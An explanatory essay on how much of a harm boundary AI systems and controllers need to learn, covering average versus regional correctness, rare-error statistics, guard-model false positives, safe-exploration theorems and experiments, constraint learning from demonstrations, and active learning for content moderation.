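# How much of the harm boundary an AI system needs to know

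## Correct everywhere or correct where the system operates

AI systems that talk to people, filter posts or control machines need some way to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. AI safety researchers treat this as the problem of placing a *harm boundary*, the line between inputs or actions that count as harmful and those that do not. A *safety specification* is whatever a system uses to place that line, whether a list of rules, a trained classifier, a score that training increases, or dispositions acquired in training. The *deployment distribution* is how often each kind of input or situation comes up once the system is in use.

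Paracetamol dosing illustrates the harm boundary, the specification and the deployment distribution. The harm boundary is the daily dose above which the drug starts to damage each person's liver. The specification is the packet's limit for adults of eight tablets in 24 hours. The deployment distribution is the mix of people who take the tablets, mostly healthy adults with headaches, plus a few who weigh very little or already have a damaged liver. Eight tablets may be too many for those few. Whether the printed limit is correct therefore depends on whether it has to be safe for every possible user, for typical users, or for every user in some stated group. "Correct" is ambiguous in the same way in AI safety work, and how much of the harm boundary a system needs to know depends on which meaning is used.

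In systems built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, the specification is often learned. A *reward model* learns from human judgements to score outputs, and developers then train the main model to earn high scores. A *guard model* is a separate classifier that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. A *jailbreak* is an input built to obtain help that safety training or a guard model should block. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model.

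### Three standards

Write h(x) for the side of the harm boundary on which an input x really falls, and s(x) for the side where the specification puts it. Three standards are then available:

- *Global correctness*: s(x) = h(x) for every possible x.
- *Average local correctness*: if x comes from the deployment distribution, the probability that s(x) ≠ h(x) is at most some small tolerance ε.
- *Regional correctness*: s(x) = h(x) for every x inside a stated region R, however rare x may be.

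Global correctness implies both regional correctness and a low average error. Regional correctness limits the average error because all the mistakes must fall outside R. If 98% of requests lie inside R, for example, the overall error rate cannot exceed 2%. But a low average error guarantees almost nothing about a particular small region, since all the errors may fall inside it.

The word "local" blurs this distinction. In research on image classifiers and similar networks, it usually describes a property that holds for every input in a region. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines a network as locally robust at an input if every other input within a set distance receives the same classification. This guarantees consistency but not correctness, since a robust network that misclassifies the central input also misclassifies the inputs around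 it. But *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) also uses "probabilistic local robustness", which measures the share of small changes around an input that leave the output intact, so a model can score highly even if some of those changes alter its output.

The choice affects both how a system behaves and what its makers can claim about it. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), training for low average error gives accurate but brittle models, while training against the worst possible perturbation gives robust but overly conservative ones. The paper proposes a compromise that tolerates errors on a small proportion of perturbations.

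Content platforms already run measurements in the spirit of the average standard. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy:

θ = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j

Here C_j is the number of views that item j received, and Y_j is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 otherwise. A violating image adds more to θ the more it is viewed, and adds nothing if nobody sees it. The measure covers only harm that got through, so it does not count a wrongly removed post as an error.

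### A filter that is wrong about 100 kinds of request

The two standards can give very different results. Suppose a filter handles 10,000 kinds of request and misclassifies 100 of them. Those 100 are obscure and together make up 0.01% of ordinary traffic. At a million requests a day, the filter makes 100 errors a day and gets 99.99% of its decisions right. Each misclassified kind turns up about once a day on average, compared with about a hundred times for each of the others.

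Someone who picks kinds of request at random, ignoring how common each one is, would find an error after about 100 tries on average, because the system misjudges one kind in a hundred. Their chance of finding at least one error within 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Someone sending requests in their ordinary proportions would need about 10,000 tries on average.

This filter fails global correctness, as it would with even one misjudged kind. It meets average local correctness at any tolerance of 0.01% or looser. Its regional correctness depends on the region. If all 100 misjudged kinds concern industrial solvents, the filter is regionally correct on cookery, homework and travel but not on solvents, where it may be wrong more often than right.

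Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. A sample of 1,000 requests from real traffic would contain no errors about 90% of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At a billion requests a day, the hypothetical filter would make 100,000 errors daily.

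Jones and colleagues also show that a single error rate does not distinguish between several different risks. They start from the probability p_i that query i produces a bad behaviour, since the same query can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries for which this probability exceeds a threshold, so it fits the average standard. Worst-query risk is the highest p_i among n queries. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour, or 1 − ∏(1 − p_i). If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the worst-query risk is also one in a million, but the aggregate risk over a million queries is about 63%.

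Real traffic has regions about as rare as the one in the example. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thinking or intent. A model that answered every message in the first group badly and everything else well would be right 99.99% of the time, like the invented filter. So OpenAI tests such regions separately. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, automated graders judged an earlier version of its GPT-5 model compliant with the desired behaviour 27% of the time, and an updated version 92%. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A test like this estimates how often a model fails inside a region, which is much more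 informative than the global average but does not show that the region contains no failures.

### Two kinds of error

The discussion so far has treated all errors alike, but a specification can err by letting harm through, which engineers call a false negative, or by blocking something harmless, a false positive. Blocking a hundred recipes raises the error rate as much as answering a hundred requests for nerve agents.

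For a given classifier, designers can usually reduce one kind of error, blocking harmless requests or missing harmful ones, only by accepting more of the other. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect harmful requests. The main classifiers blocked most of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and alternatives that blocked fewer missed many harmful requests.

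The trade-off gets worse when harmful cases are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If we assume, for illustration, that the test is 99% accurate for both ill and healthy people, screening a million people would find 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag 9,999 who are healthy.

An error rate also depends on its denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) counts the same wrongful removals on Facebook and Instagram as about one in ten of all removals and less than one in a thousand of all posts. Neither figure measures how much harmful material stayed up, which requires data on prevalence. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives both removal accuracy and prevalence for the first half of 2026. About 91% of removals on Facebook were correct, and the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual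 activity there fell to between 0.07 and 0.08%.

A platform can tolerate numbers like these because wrongly removing one holiday photo, or missing one nude picture, does limited damage. In biology, wrongly allowing a request can do far more harm than wrongly blocking one. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and rerouted to a less capable model because misuse could be catastrophic and harmless work can look like harmful work. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop. As a safety margin, Anthropic's guard models therefore also block some requests that are very likely harmless. In August 2026 the company narrowed this margin, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its tests.

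An average can obscure false positives as well as missed harms. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a biologist would have triggered them in almost every session.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) states when a small average error is good enough. It outlines an argument that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company would be safe. The argument allows mistakes in up to a fraction ε of cases, so it also needs the claim that a system with this error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in its setting. The paper calls a setting low-stakes when ρk is small relative to the total value at stake, where ρ bounds the loss from any single decision and k is the delay before developers can retrain the system. The product ρk is roughly the most damage the system can do before anyone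 corrects it. Buhl and colleagues keep it small by confining the agent to an offline data centre that operators regularly reset. If one mistake could help start an epidemic, ρ is enormous, and a low average error gives little assurance that the system is safe.

### Why aim for correctness everywhere

High stakes are one reason to want a specification with no gaps at all. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems that carry quantitative safety guarantees, and they rank specifications by how much safety each would grant if successfully implemented:

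| Level | What serves as the specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The intuitions and preferences of a group of human judges |
| 2 | Ordinary-language text, interpreted by an opaque AI system |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise |
| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | Components written by AI, each audited by people |
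| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

Level 7 includes global correctness and goes further. But the ranking orders specifications by what they would deliver "if successfully implemented". It does not address what resources they would require, whether anyone can write them, or whether a given deployment needs them. One can accept the whole ranking and still think Level 3 is adequate for a warehouse robot. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the right specification depends on the application, and that engineers routinely write specifications for automated controllers. Their case for high accuracy is stronger for systems that plan and optimise well, because such systems may exploit the places where a stand-in for harm differs from harm itself.

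In contested cases, there may also be no settled h(x) for a specification to match until someone makes a ruling. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, with edge cases on which people disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular responses to distressed users were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

Even with h settled, nobody could confirm global correctness by checking every case. A vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10^94 requests of just twenty pieces. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) say that testing every pair of query and output is impossible. They propose to estimate an upper bound on the probability of harm for each action as it comes up, and to reject the action if the bound is too high.

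A mathematical proof can cover a whole region without listing its members, but someone must first state the property formally, and the computation is hard. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* notes that verifying neural networks is NP-complete and that the worst-case amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Sampling takes less effort but proves less. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing a test driver to intervene, from which one might conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a million miles without a failure shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three per million. A larger problem is that the result holds only for the conditions of the test. If other drivers grow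 used to these cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the test conditions no longer match those on the road.

Their own design for such a car requires only regional correctness. The car must satisfy a full specification within stated driving scenarios and a smaller core specification outside them. Monitors check whether the assumptions still hold and, if not, hand control to a backup system. A controller may need to know even less, only its critical set, which is the unsafe actions it would choose if nothing forbade them.

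## Which safety constraints a controller needs to learn

The idea of a critical set comes from research on controllers for machines. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) asked which mistakes about safety would leave a controller's behaviour unchanged. They proved that a constraint can be wrong about many actions and still produce exactly the right behaviour.

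The starting point is a *failure set* of states that the machine must never enter. To stay out of it, the controller has to check more than one step ahead. A car travelling towards a cliff at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the edge, it is still outside the failure set, but no action can keep it from going over.

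Removing all such doomed states and the failures themselves leaves the *viability kernel*, the largest set of states in which the system always has some action that keeps it inside the set. For the car, the kernel contains every combination of distance and speed that leaves room to brake. The *viable set* consists of the state-action pairs that lead to a state in the kernel, and its edge is the harm boundary for this kind of machine. A controller that starts in the kernel and always takes a viable action never fails. It does not need to predict long trajectories, because each viable action leads to a state with another viable action.

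Learning the whole viable set from data takes many samples, so Massiani and colleagues ask what one particular controller needs. They start from its *nominal policy*, meaning what it would do if no safety constraint applied. Given a set K of permitted state-action pairs, the controller takes the permitted action with the lowest cost

J(s, a) = ‖a − π(s)‖²

where π(s) is the nominal action in state s. In other words, it departs from the nominal policy as little as K allows. If K is the viable set, the result is the best safe policy. "Best" here means only "closest to the nominal policy", so a controller with a poor plan will also have a poor best safe policy.

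### Which mistakes are harmless

Suppose that in some state the car's accelerator has settings from 0 to 10, settings up to 4 are safe, and the nominal policy outputs 6. The best safe action is 4, which is 2 away from the nominal action.

| Setting | Really safe? | What K must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to just below 4 | Yes | Nothing: it may permit or forbid these |
| 4 | Yes | Permit it |
| Just above 4, up to 8 | No (critical) | Forbid all of these |
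| Above 8, up to 10 | No | Nothing: it may permit or forbid these |

The critical set contains the unsafe actions that are at least as close to the nominal action as the best safe action is. A controller barred only from the nominal action, 6, would move to 5.9 or 6.1, which are also unsafe, so the set must include those too. It also includes 8, because 8 and the best safe action, 4, are equally close to 6. In a state where the nominal action is safe, it is itself the best safe action and no unsafe action can be as close, so that state adds nothing to the critical set.

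The paper's Theorem 6 makes this exact. Write Q_V for the viable set, Q_crit for the critical set and OPT(K) for the policy that results from constraining the controller with K. Let K be a closed set, meaning one that includes its own edges, and let it contain the best safe policy. Then, for every state s in the viability kernel,

OPT(K)(s) = OPT(Q_V)(s) if and only if K ∩ Q_crit = ∅

K must exclude the whole critical set. Suppose it allowed one critical action. That action is at least as good as the best safe one by the controller's objective, so the controller would either prefer it or treat the two as tied. A controller constrained by the true viable set would rule the action out, so the two policies would differ.

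For the other direction, suppose that K contains the best safe action and no critical actions. The controller's chosen action has a cost no higher than that of the best safe action, because that action was available. Any action with a cost that low is either viable or critical, and K contains no critical ones, so the chosen action is viable. No viable action has a lower cost than the best safe one, so the chosen action must itself be a best safe action. Such an action always leads back into the kernel, so matching the best safe policy in every state keeps the system safe indefinitely.

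The theorem requires K to be correct throughout a region made up of the best safe actions and the critical set. K can be wrong about everything outside that region, but a low error rate inside it does not help. For example, if K forbids every setting from just above 4 up to 8 except a sliver around 5.5, the sliver is less than 1% of the range. But the controller chooses the permitted setting closest to 6, so it chooses a setting in the sliver every time it enters that state.

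Engineers who learn safe sets usually accept only sets that lie entirely inside the viable set. Massiani and colleagues argue that this caution is unnecessary when the constraint serves one known controller. The learned set may then contain unsafe actions, as long as the controller would always choose a different action.

### The hovership experiments

The theorem also suggests an efficient way to gather data. The learner keeps a running estimate of K and always takes the permitted action closest to the nominal one. If K wrongly permits a critical action, the controller will by definition tend to choose it, so the learner keeps encountering the mistake until the data rule it out. It never has to try remote actions just to learn about them.

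Massiani and colleagues tested this on the hovership, a toy simulation. Its state is one number between 0 and 2, and its control input is one number between 0 and 0.8. The learner modelled the constraint with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts values at untried points from nearby tried ones and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The learner began with a cautious estimate and ran for 20 episodes, each of which ended after ten steps, or earlier if the craft failed.

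In one run, the nominal policy was a fixed linear controller, a = 0.7 − 0.3s. The learner collected 196 samples and failed four times, the last time in episode 15. Its final policy differed from the best safe policy by 2% of the action range on average and 10% at most. That policy kept the craft safe when it started in nearly any state in the viability kernel, even though the learned constraint missed 43% of the viable set.

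In the other run, the nominal policy picked actions uniformly at random. It could pick any unsafe action, so the critical set included every unsafe action available in the kernel. The learner therefore had to recover nearly the whole boundary, and after 197 samples its constraint fell 9% short of the viable set.

Both runs had a budget of 20 episodes of ten steps, so their sample counts were bound to be nearly equal and don't show a saving of data. The random run learned 91% of the viable set within that budget, since learning everything takes little data with one state variable and one input. The saving would probably be larger in systems with many variables, where a fixed controller passes through only a small part of a vast viable set, but the hovership experiment doesn't show this. It does show that a controller can behave almost perfectly while its constraint leaves out two-fifths of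 the safe actions. Those errors are cautious ones. The theorem also allows K to contain unsafe actions, and the 43% figure is no evidence of what happens in practice when it does.

### When the controller changes

Theorem 6 assumes fixed dynamics, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and a single nominal policy known in advance. The learning method also assumes that the learner can observe failures and is allowed to have some. Four crashes are acceptable for a simulated craft but not for an airliner. Some harms also take time to show. A paracetamol overdose damages the liver over days, so a learner that recorded only how the patient felt after an hour would label it safe.

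The assumption of a fixed nominal policy is probably the hardest of these to keep, because the purpose of training is usually to change the policy. In the accelerator example, K might permit setting 4 and everything from 8.5 to 10. With a nominal setting of 6, the controller takes 4, which is correct. If further training raises the nominal setting to 9, the controller takes 9, because K permits it, and the car is lost. K's error in permitting 9 was harmless under the old policy and is fatal under the new one, although neither K nor the harm boundary has changed.

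A change in the other direction does less damage. If the nominal setting falls to 2, which K forbids, the controller still takes 4, which is safe but departs unnecessarily from the plan.

Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their argument applies to each policy separately, and that the critical set changes whenever the policy does. They leave open how many extra samples a changing policy requires. The number depends partly on *coverage*, a bound on how much more often the new policy takes an action than the policy that produced the data. A machine that might receive any task is in much the same position as the random hovership controller, for which the learner could not ignore any part of the boundary.

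### Exploring only as far as the goal requires

Other methods drop the permission to fail. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, consider a robot that knows how it moves but not where the obstacles are. An unknown function q describes safety, and a location x is safe if q(x) ≥ 0. The robot can measure q, with some noise, wherever it stands. A Gaussian process turns the measurements into a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) that hold everywhere with high probability, and these bounds define two sets:

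- The *pessimistic safe set* contains the locations where l(x) ≥ 0, which are safe even on the worst plausible reading of the data.
- The *optimistic safe set* contains the locations where u(x) ≥ 0, which might be safe on the most favourable reading.

The true safe set lies between the pessimistic set and the optimistic set. Each measurement can enlarge the pessimistic set and shrink the optimistic one. The robot travels only through the pessimistic set, and only to places from which it can return to a known safe area.

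Mapping everything in this way would be wasteful for a robot that only needs to reach a destination. In goal-directed exploration, the robot therefore compares the best destination in the pessimistic set with the best one in the optimistic set. If the optimistic one is better, the robot goes to the safe location nearest that destination that is still uncertain enough to be worth measuring, takes a measurement and compares again. Once the pessimistic one is at least as good, the robot goes there and stops.

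Suppose the robot can safely get within 5 metres of its goal, and the optimistic set contains a spot 3 metres from the goal. The robot measures near that spot because it might be able to get closer. If the measurements rule the spot out, and nothing left in the optimistic set is closer than 5 metres, exploration ends. Large areas may still be unmapped, but the robot would have no better place to go even if every uncertain location turned out to be safe.

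Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the robot stays safe throughout and stops after a finite number of measurements. The number n satisfies

n / (β_n γ_n) ≤ C / ε²

where ε is the precision to which the robot learns q, β_n sets the width of the confidence bounds, γ_n measures how much n measurements can reveal, and C depends on the noise. Halving ε at least quadruples the limit on n. The same limit applies to a robot that maps the entire domain, so aiming at a goal brings no guaranteed saving in the worst case. How much it saves depends on where the obstacles happen to be.

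Three simulations with a model car show how the amount of exploration needed can vary. In the first, the car reached its goal through a cluttered environment. In the second, it had to explore almost the whole domain to get around a large obstacle. In the third, the goal itself was unsafe, and the car determined that it could not get there and settled on the best reachable spot without exploring everything. The car never violated the safety constraint. Nobody could have known beforehand how much of the boundary it would need to learn in each simulation, because that depended on obstacles it had not yet found.

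Learning safely requires prior knowledge. The robot needs an accurate model of its own motion, a safe place to start, and a guarantee that q varies smoothly enough for it to infer nearby values from one measurement. It must also be able to approach danger and then retreat. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can only swing anticlockwise towards an unseen obstacle. By the time it is close enough to detect the obstacle, it can no longer avoid a collision. The hovership learner needed no model of its dynamics, but it failed at times while learning.

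In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) had earlier proposed a stopping rule for a harder case, in which the agent does not know the rewards either. To decide when to stop, the agent plans in a hypothetical world that favours exploration. Every location that might be safe counts as safe, uncertain locations are assigned the highest plausible reward, and locations already known to be safe are assigned the lowest. If the best plan there stays inside the known safe region, the agent stops learning about safety and concentrates on reward. Wachi and Sui prove that the agent stays safe with high probability and that its eventual policy is close to optimal.

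Their rule tends to stop late because it treats a location as safe even when that is unlikely. They also offer a version that weights each location by its probability of being safe. This version performs better in practice but doesn't guarantee near-optimal reward. The choice of version doesn't affect safety, since the agent only enters locations it has already certified as safe.

### When the best policy lies outside the first safe set

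Local knowledge of the boundary reduces how much a controller must learn only if the controller can tell which part of the boundary matters. The hovership learner could tell from its nominal policy. A learner that is still searching for a good policy has no such guide, and if it only optimizes within its known safe set, it may never find much better options just outside that set.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, build their method around this problem. ActSafe is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent knows the reward and the cost of each action but not how the environment will respond. It begins with a few policies that are known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or from human demonstrations, and learns in two stages:

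1. It ignores the task and runs whichever safe policy would teach it most about the environment. As its uncertainty shrinks, it can certify more policies as safe.
2. After a set number of episodes, it looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that are safe under every plausible model of the environment.

Under their assumptions, As and colleagues prove that the agent is safe in every episode with high probability and ends up within ε of the best policy it could have reached. The safe set grows by adding policies close to ones already in it, so a better safe policy may remain out of reach if only unsafe policies lie between them. The proof can also require an enormous number of episodes. One term grows with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that term by 64.

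In experiments with sparse rewards, where the agent gets no hint that it is approaching the goal, ActSafe did much better on three navigation tasks than a greedy version that pursued reward from the start, and it broke the safety constraint only once. On simpler pendulum and cart-pole tasks, it incurred no safety costs while learning. A variant that planned with its average prediction instead of the worst plausible one earned more reward but was unsafe.

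The warm-up period in the navigation experiments weakens the claim of safety throughout learning. The agents learned from camera images with neural networks, and a network with random initial weights can't predict what is safe. As and colleagues therefore gave every agent a warm-up of 200,000 steps, under 5% of the total data, in which safety violations carried no penalty. Like the hovership, these agents were allowed to fail, in their case at the start of training. In a real deployment, the warm-up would have to take place somewhere that failures do no harm.

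ActSafe's objection is decisive against learners that seek reward only within the region they already know to be safe. It has less force against the goal-directed method of Prajapat and colleagues, who make the same criticism of greedy search and use the optimistic set to avoid it. Their robot always has a candidate destination outside its known safe region until it has shown that no destination there is worth reaching. But the robot needs a model of its own motion to identify that candidate, and the ActSafe agent lacks such a model. A learner with less prior knowledge of what a good policy looks like has to map more of the boundary to find one.

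### Actions that do not go as planned

All the methods described so far, except ActSafe, assume that an action does what the controller intends. But a rover on sand may skid into places it would never choose to enter, so it needs to know about those places too.

Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, adapt goal-directed exploration to this situation. In a world divided into discrete cells, their robot treats a cell as safe only if the cell itself is safe, the robot can return from it to the starting region whatever random slips occur, and every cell where the robot might land while trying to reach that cell is also safe and allows a return. They compared the method with an earlier goal-directed algorithm that treats outcomes as certain, which they modified to re-plan whenever its next intended step looked unsafe.

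| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | Earlier algorithm | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous space, 425 trials | Earlier algorithm | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed when stuck | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Pushing unknown objects, 55 trials | Earlier algorithm | 36.4% | 50.9% |
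| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, less noise assumed | 81.8% | 3.6% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, more noise assumed | 76.4% | 0% |

The robot's moves on the grid went as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise ended in one of two diagonal cells. The new method explored an average of about 1,750 states per trial, compared with about 560 for the old one. Part of that gap arose because a trial ended as soon as the robot broke the limit.

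In about 23% of the continuous trials, the standard version of the new method neither reached the goal nor broke the limit, which mostly indicates excessive caution. The relaxed version narrows its confidence bounds by 1% each time it runs out of targets, down to a fixed minimum. This raised the success rate by 18 percentage points and the violation rate by 3. The relaxed version would suit a robot whose violations do little harm, such as occasionally tipping over a bottle, but not one that handles explosives.

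Shinde and colleagues also ran the method on a real robot arm, which had to cross a table among crisp tubes weighted with different amounts of rock. In both layouts they report, the arm crossed without tipping any tube too far. The method still requires some prior knowledge of how smoothly safety varies and how random the outcomes are. In continuous spaces, it also no longer guarantees a safe return, so a robot can stay safe but get stranded.

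### Constraints learned from demonstrations

A learner that is not allowed to fail or explore has to get its constraints from people, either by asking when it is unsure or by watching what they do. Learning by watching is hard because a demonstration shows what someone did but not what they were avoiding. For example, a driver who never turns left may be obeying a rule or may have had no reason to turn left.

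*Inverse reinforcement learning*, a common approach, infers a reward that would explain the behaviour and then optimises it. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that this can be unsafe even when the demonstrator is perfect. Suppose a delivery robot may take a risky shortcut on at most half of its trips, and its best policy is to take it on exactly half. Without the limit, that policy would be optimal only if taking the shortcut and avoiding it were equally good. Any reward that explains the demonstration therefore also makes it optimal to take the shortcut on every trip, which breaks the limit. Adding a penalty for unsafe behaviour does not always fix this. Lindner and colleagues show that two tasks can share the same constraints even though no single penalty explains the best behaviour in both.

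CoCoRL uses several demonstrations that share unknown constraints but may have different, unknown goals. It describes each policy by the expected totals of measurable features, such as time spent speeding or too close to the car in front, with later events counting for less. It assumes that each safety constraint sets an upper limit on a weighted sum of these totals.

If two drivers are both safe under those assumptions, so is any mixture of them. Say that one driver speeds for 8 minutes and brakes hard twice, and the other speeds for 2 minutes and brakes hard six times. A policy that tosses a coin before each trip to decide which driver to copy will, on average, speed for 5 minutes and brake hard four times. Each of its safety costs is therefore halfway between theirs. Since neither driver exceeds any limit, the mixture cannot either, whatever the weights and limits are.

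CoCoRL therefore treats as safe every policy whose feature totals are a mixture of those in the demonstrations. Given a new task, it looks for the best policy within that set. The demonstrators must have been safe but didn't have to be good at their tasks. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, because for any policy outside the set, there are constraints under which all the demonstrations would have been optimal and that policy would be unsafe.

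This guarantee has little practical value with a single demonstration. The only mixture of one policy is the policy itself, so the learner can certify only behaviour with the same feature totals as the demonstrator's. Demonstrations of several tasks can let it certify more. For example, a learner that has watched safe left and right turns may be able to certify a way of driving straight on, if the feature totals of driving straight on lie between those of the turns.

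Doing well on the new task takes far more data than staying safe. The true set of safe policies is a many-sided shape in the space of feature totals, and if rewards also depend linearly on the features, some best policy for each task sits at one of the shape's corners. Lindner and colleagues prove that the learner's expected shortfall in reward tends to zero as demonstrations accumulate, if each demonstrator behaves optimally and new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' tasks. But the number of corners can be on the order of n^⌊d/2⌋ for n constraints and d features, which is 100,000 when both are ten. By the formula in the proof, the learner would then need about 29 million demonstrations to be 95% sure of no shortfall. This is a worst case, and the learner doesn't need to know about corners that no task in the distribution favours.

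In the car accelerator example, the constraint set contained unsafe settings that the old controller happened not to use, and a new controller used one. CoCoRL's set contains only safe policies, so if the best policy for a new task lies at an unvisited corner, the learner earns less reward but stays safe. This guarantee depends on the dynamics staying the same. On an icy road, the same way of driving leads to different feature totals, so the demonstrators' record on dry tarmac no longer proves that copying them is safe.

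## Learning the line from few labels in content moderation

A content platform can ask people directly whether a post or advert breaks a rule, instead of inferring limits from demonstrations. Each answer takes reviewers' time, so the platform wants to locate the harm boundary with as few answers as possible. *Active learning* means choosing which examples people label instead of picking them at random.

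### Searching for a threshold

Suppose a platform ranks 1,000 ads from least to most exaggerated. A reviewer would accept every ad up to some rank and reject every ad above it, but the platform doesn't know that rank. It first asks about ad 500. If the reviewer accepts it, the platform knows that the 499 ads ranked below it are acceptable too. It then asks about ad 750, and each further question halves the remaining range. Ten questions are enough, because the line could fall in 1,001 places and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

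Ten random labels would leave about 180 ads undecided on average, unless the line lay near one end. To locate the line exactly, the reviewer would have to label the two ads on either side of it, which takes about 667 random labels on average. Most of those labels add nothing, because once the reviewer has accepted ad 500, we already know they would accept ad 100.

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the general rule that reaching an error rate of ε takes about 1/ε random labels but only about log₂(1/ε) well-chosen ones, so a task that needs a million random labels needs about 20 chosen ones. The learner still has to collect about 1/ε examples, but most of them can stay unlabelled. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses the same threshold search as its standard example of how many labels active learning can save, and specifies that the labels contain no errors.

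### When the saving shrinks

Real ads differ in many ways at once, so no single ranking puts all the harmful ones at one end. A more general method, known as CAL after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, keeps every rule that fits the labels so far. If those rules all agree about a new ad, CAL infers its label. Otherwise, it requests one. The number of labels requested depends on how fast the range of ads the rules disagree about shrinks.

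The *disagreement coefficient*, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures this. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, explains it as how much of the space is still ambiguous among rules with error at most r, relative to r. In symbols,

θ = sup P[DIS(B(h\*, r))] / r, taken over all r > 0

where h\* is the best rule, B(h\*, r) is the set of rules that differ from it on at most a share r of ads, and DIS is the set of ads on which some two of those rules disagree.

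In the ranking example, a rule within 1% of the true line can be up to 1% too high or too low. Such rules disagree about 2% of the ads, so θ is 2. But suppose no ad is harmful, and each rule can flag a different small group of ads anywhere in the collection. Every rule that flags 1% of the ads is then within 1% of the truth, and together these rules disagree about every ad. So θ is at least 100, and it grows without limit as the groups get smaller.

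CAL needs roughly θ d log(1/ε) labels, where d measures how flexible the rules are. It keeps the threshold search's large reduction in labels when θ is small, but can lose it entirely when θ is large. *Activized Learning* (2011) notes that for many problems active learning is no better in the worst case than labelling randomly chosen examples.

Errors in the labels also reduce the saving. If even the best rule disagrees with the labels on a share ν of ads, an active learner may need on the order of dν²/ε² labels, compared with dν/ε² for a random sample. At ν = 5%, the active learner needs about a twentieth as many labels, however small ε becomes. This is a problem for moderation because reviewers presumably disagree most about borderline ads, which are the ones an active learner sends them.

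In one of Dasgupta's simulations, with ten-dimensional data and a best possible error of 5%, an active learner needed 50 labels to reach an accuracy that took about 500 labels when examples were chosen at random. It had no advantage until the error was down to about 8%. The simulation also used information about the best rule, which no real learner would have, so it shows roughly how well this kind of method could do under ideal conditions.

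Learning from few labels also depends on the supply of borderline examples. Sharma studies classifiers with flat boundaries and compares a learner that can only pick from collected examples with one that can write its own. If informative examples are very rare and the first learner can inspect only a fixed number of unlabelled examples, it may need on the order of 1/ε labels, while the second needs only about log(1/ε). An advertising company with billions of ads probably has plenty of borderline cases. A small forum may have too few, but its moderators could write some.

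### Harm far from the known line

Suppose the line for the 1,000 ranked ads is at 700, but ads 201 to 210 are also harmful because they sell counterfeit medicines, though in unexaggerated language. The threshold search checks ad 500, then 750, then 625, and closes in on 700 without going below 500. After ten labels it has found the line, but all ten medicine ads would be approved because they fall below it. Another hundred labels around 700 would not reveal the mistake.

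Random sampling would need about 90 labels on average to find one of the medicine ads, and about 260 labels for a 95% chance of finding one. If the harmful ads form one unbroken block, a binary search on each side of the first one found can then locate the block's edges with about 17 more labels.

No cleverer strategy avoids the slow first stage. Dasgupta proves this in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, with an argument that works for any small hidden pocket of harmful ads. If the ads are divided into 100 equal groups and exactly one group is harmful, a harmless label rules out only the group it came from. A learner therefore has to check about half the groups to have an even chance of finding the harmful one.

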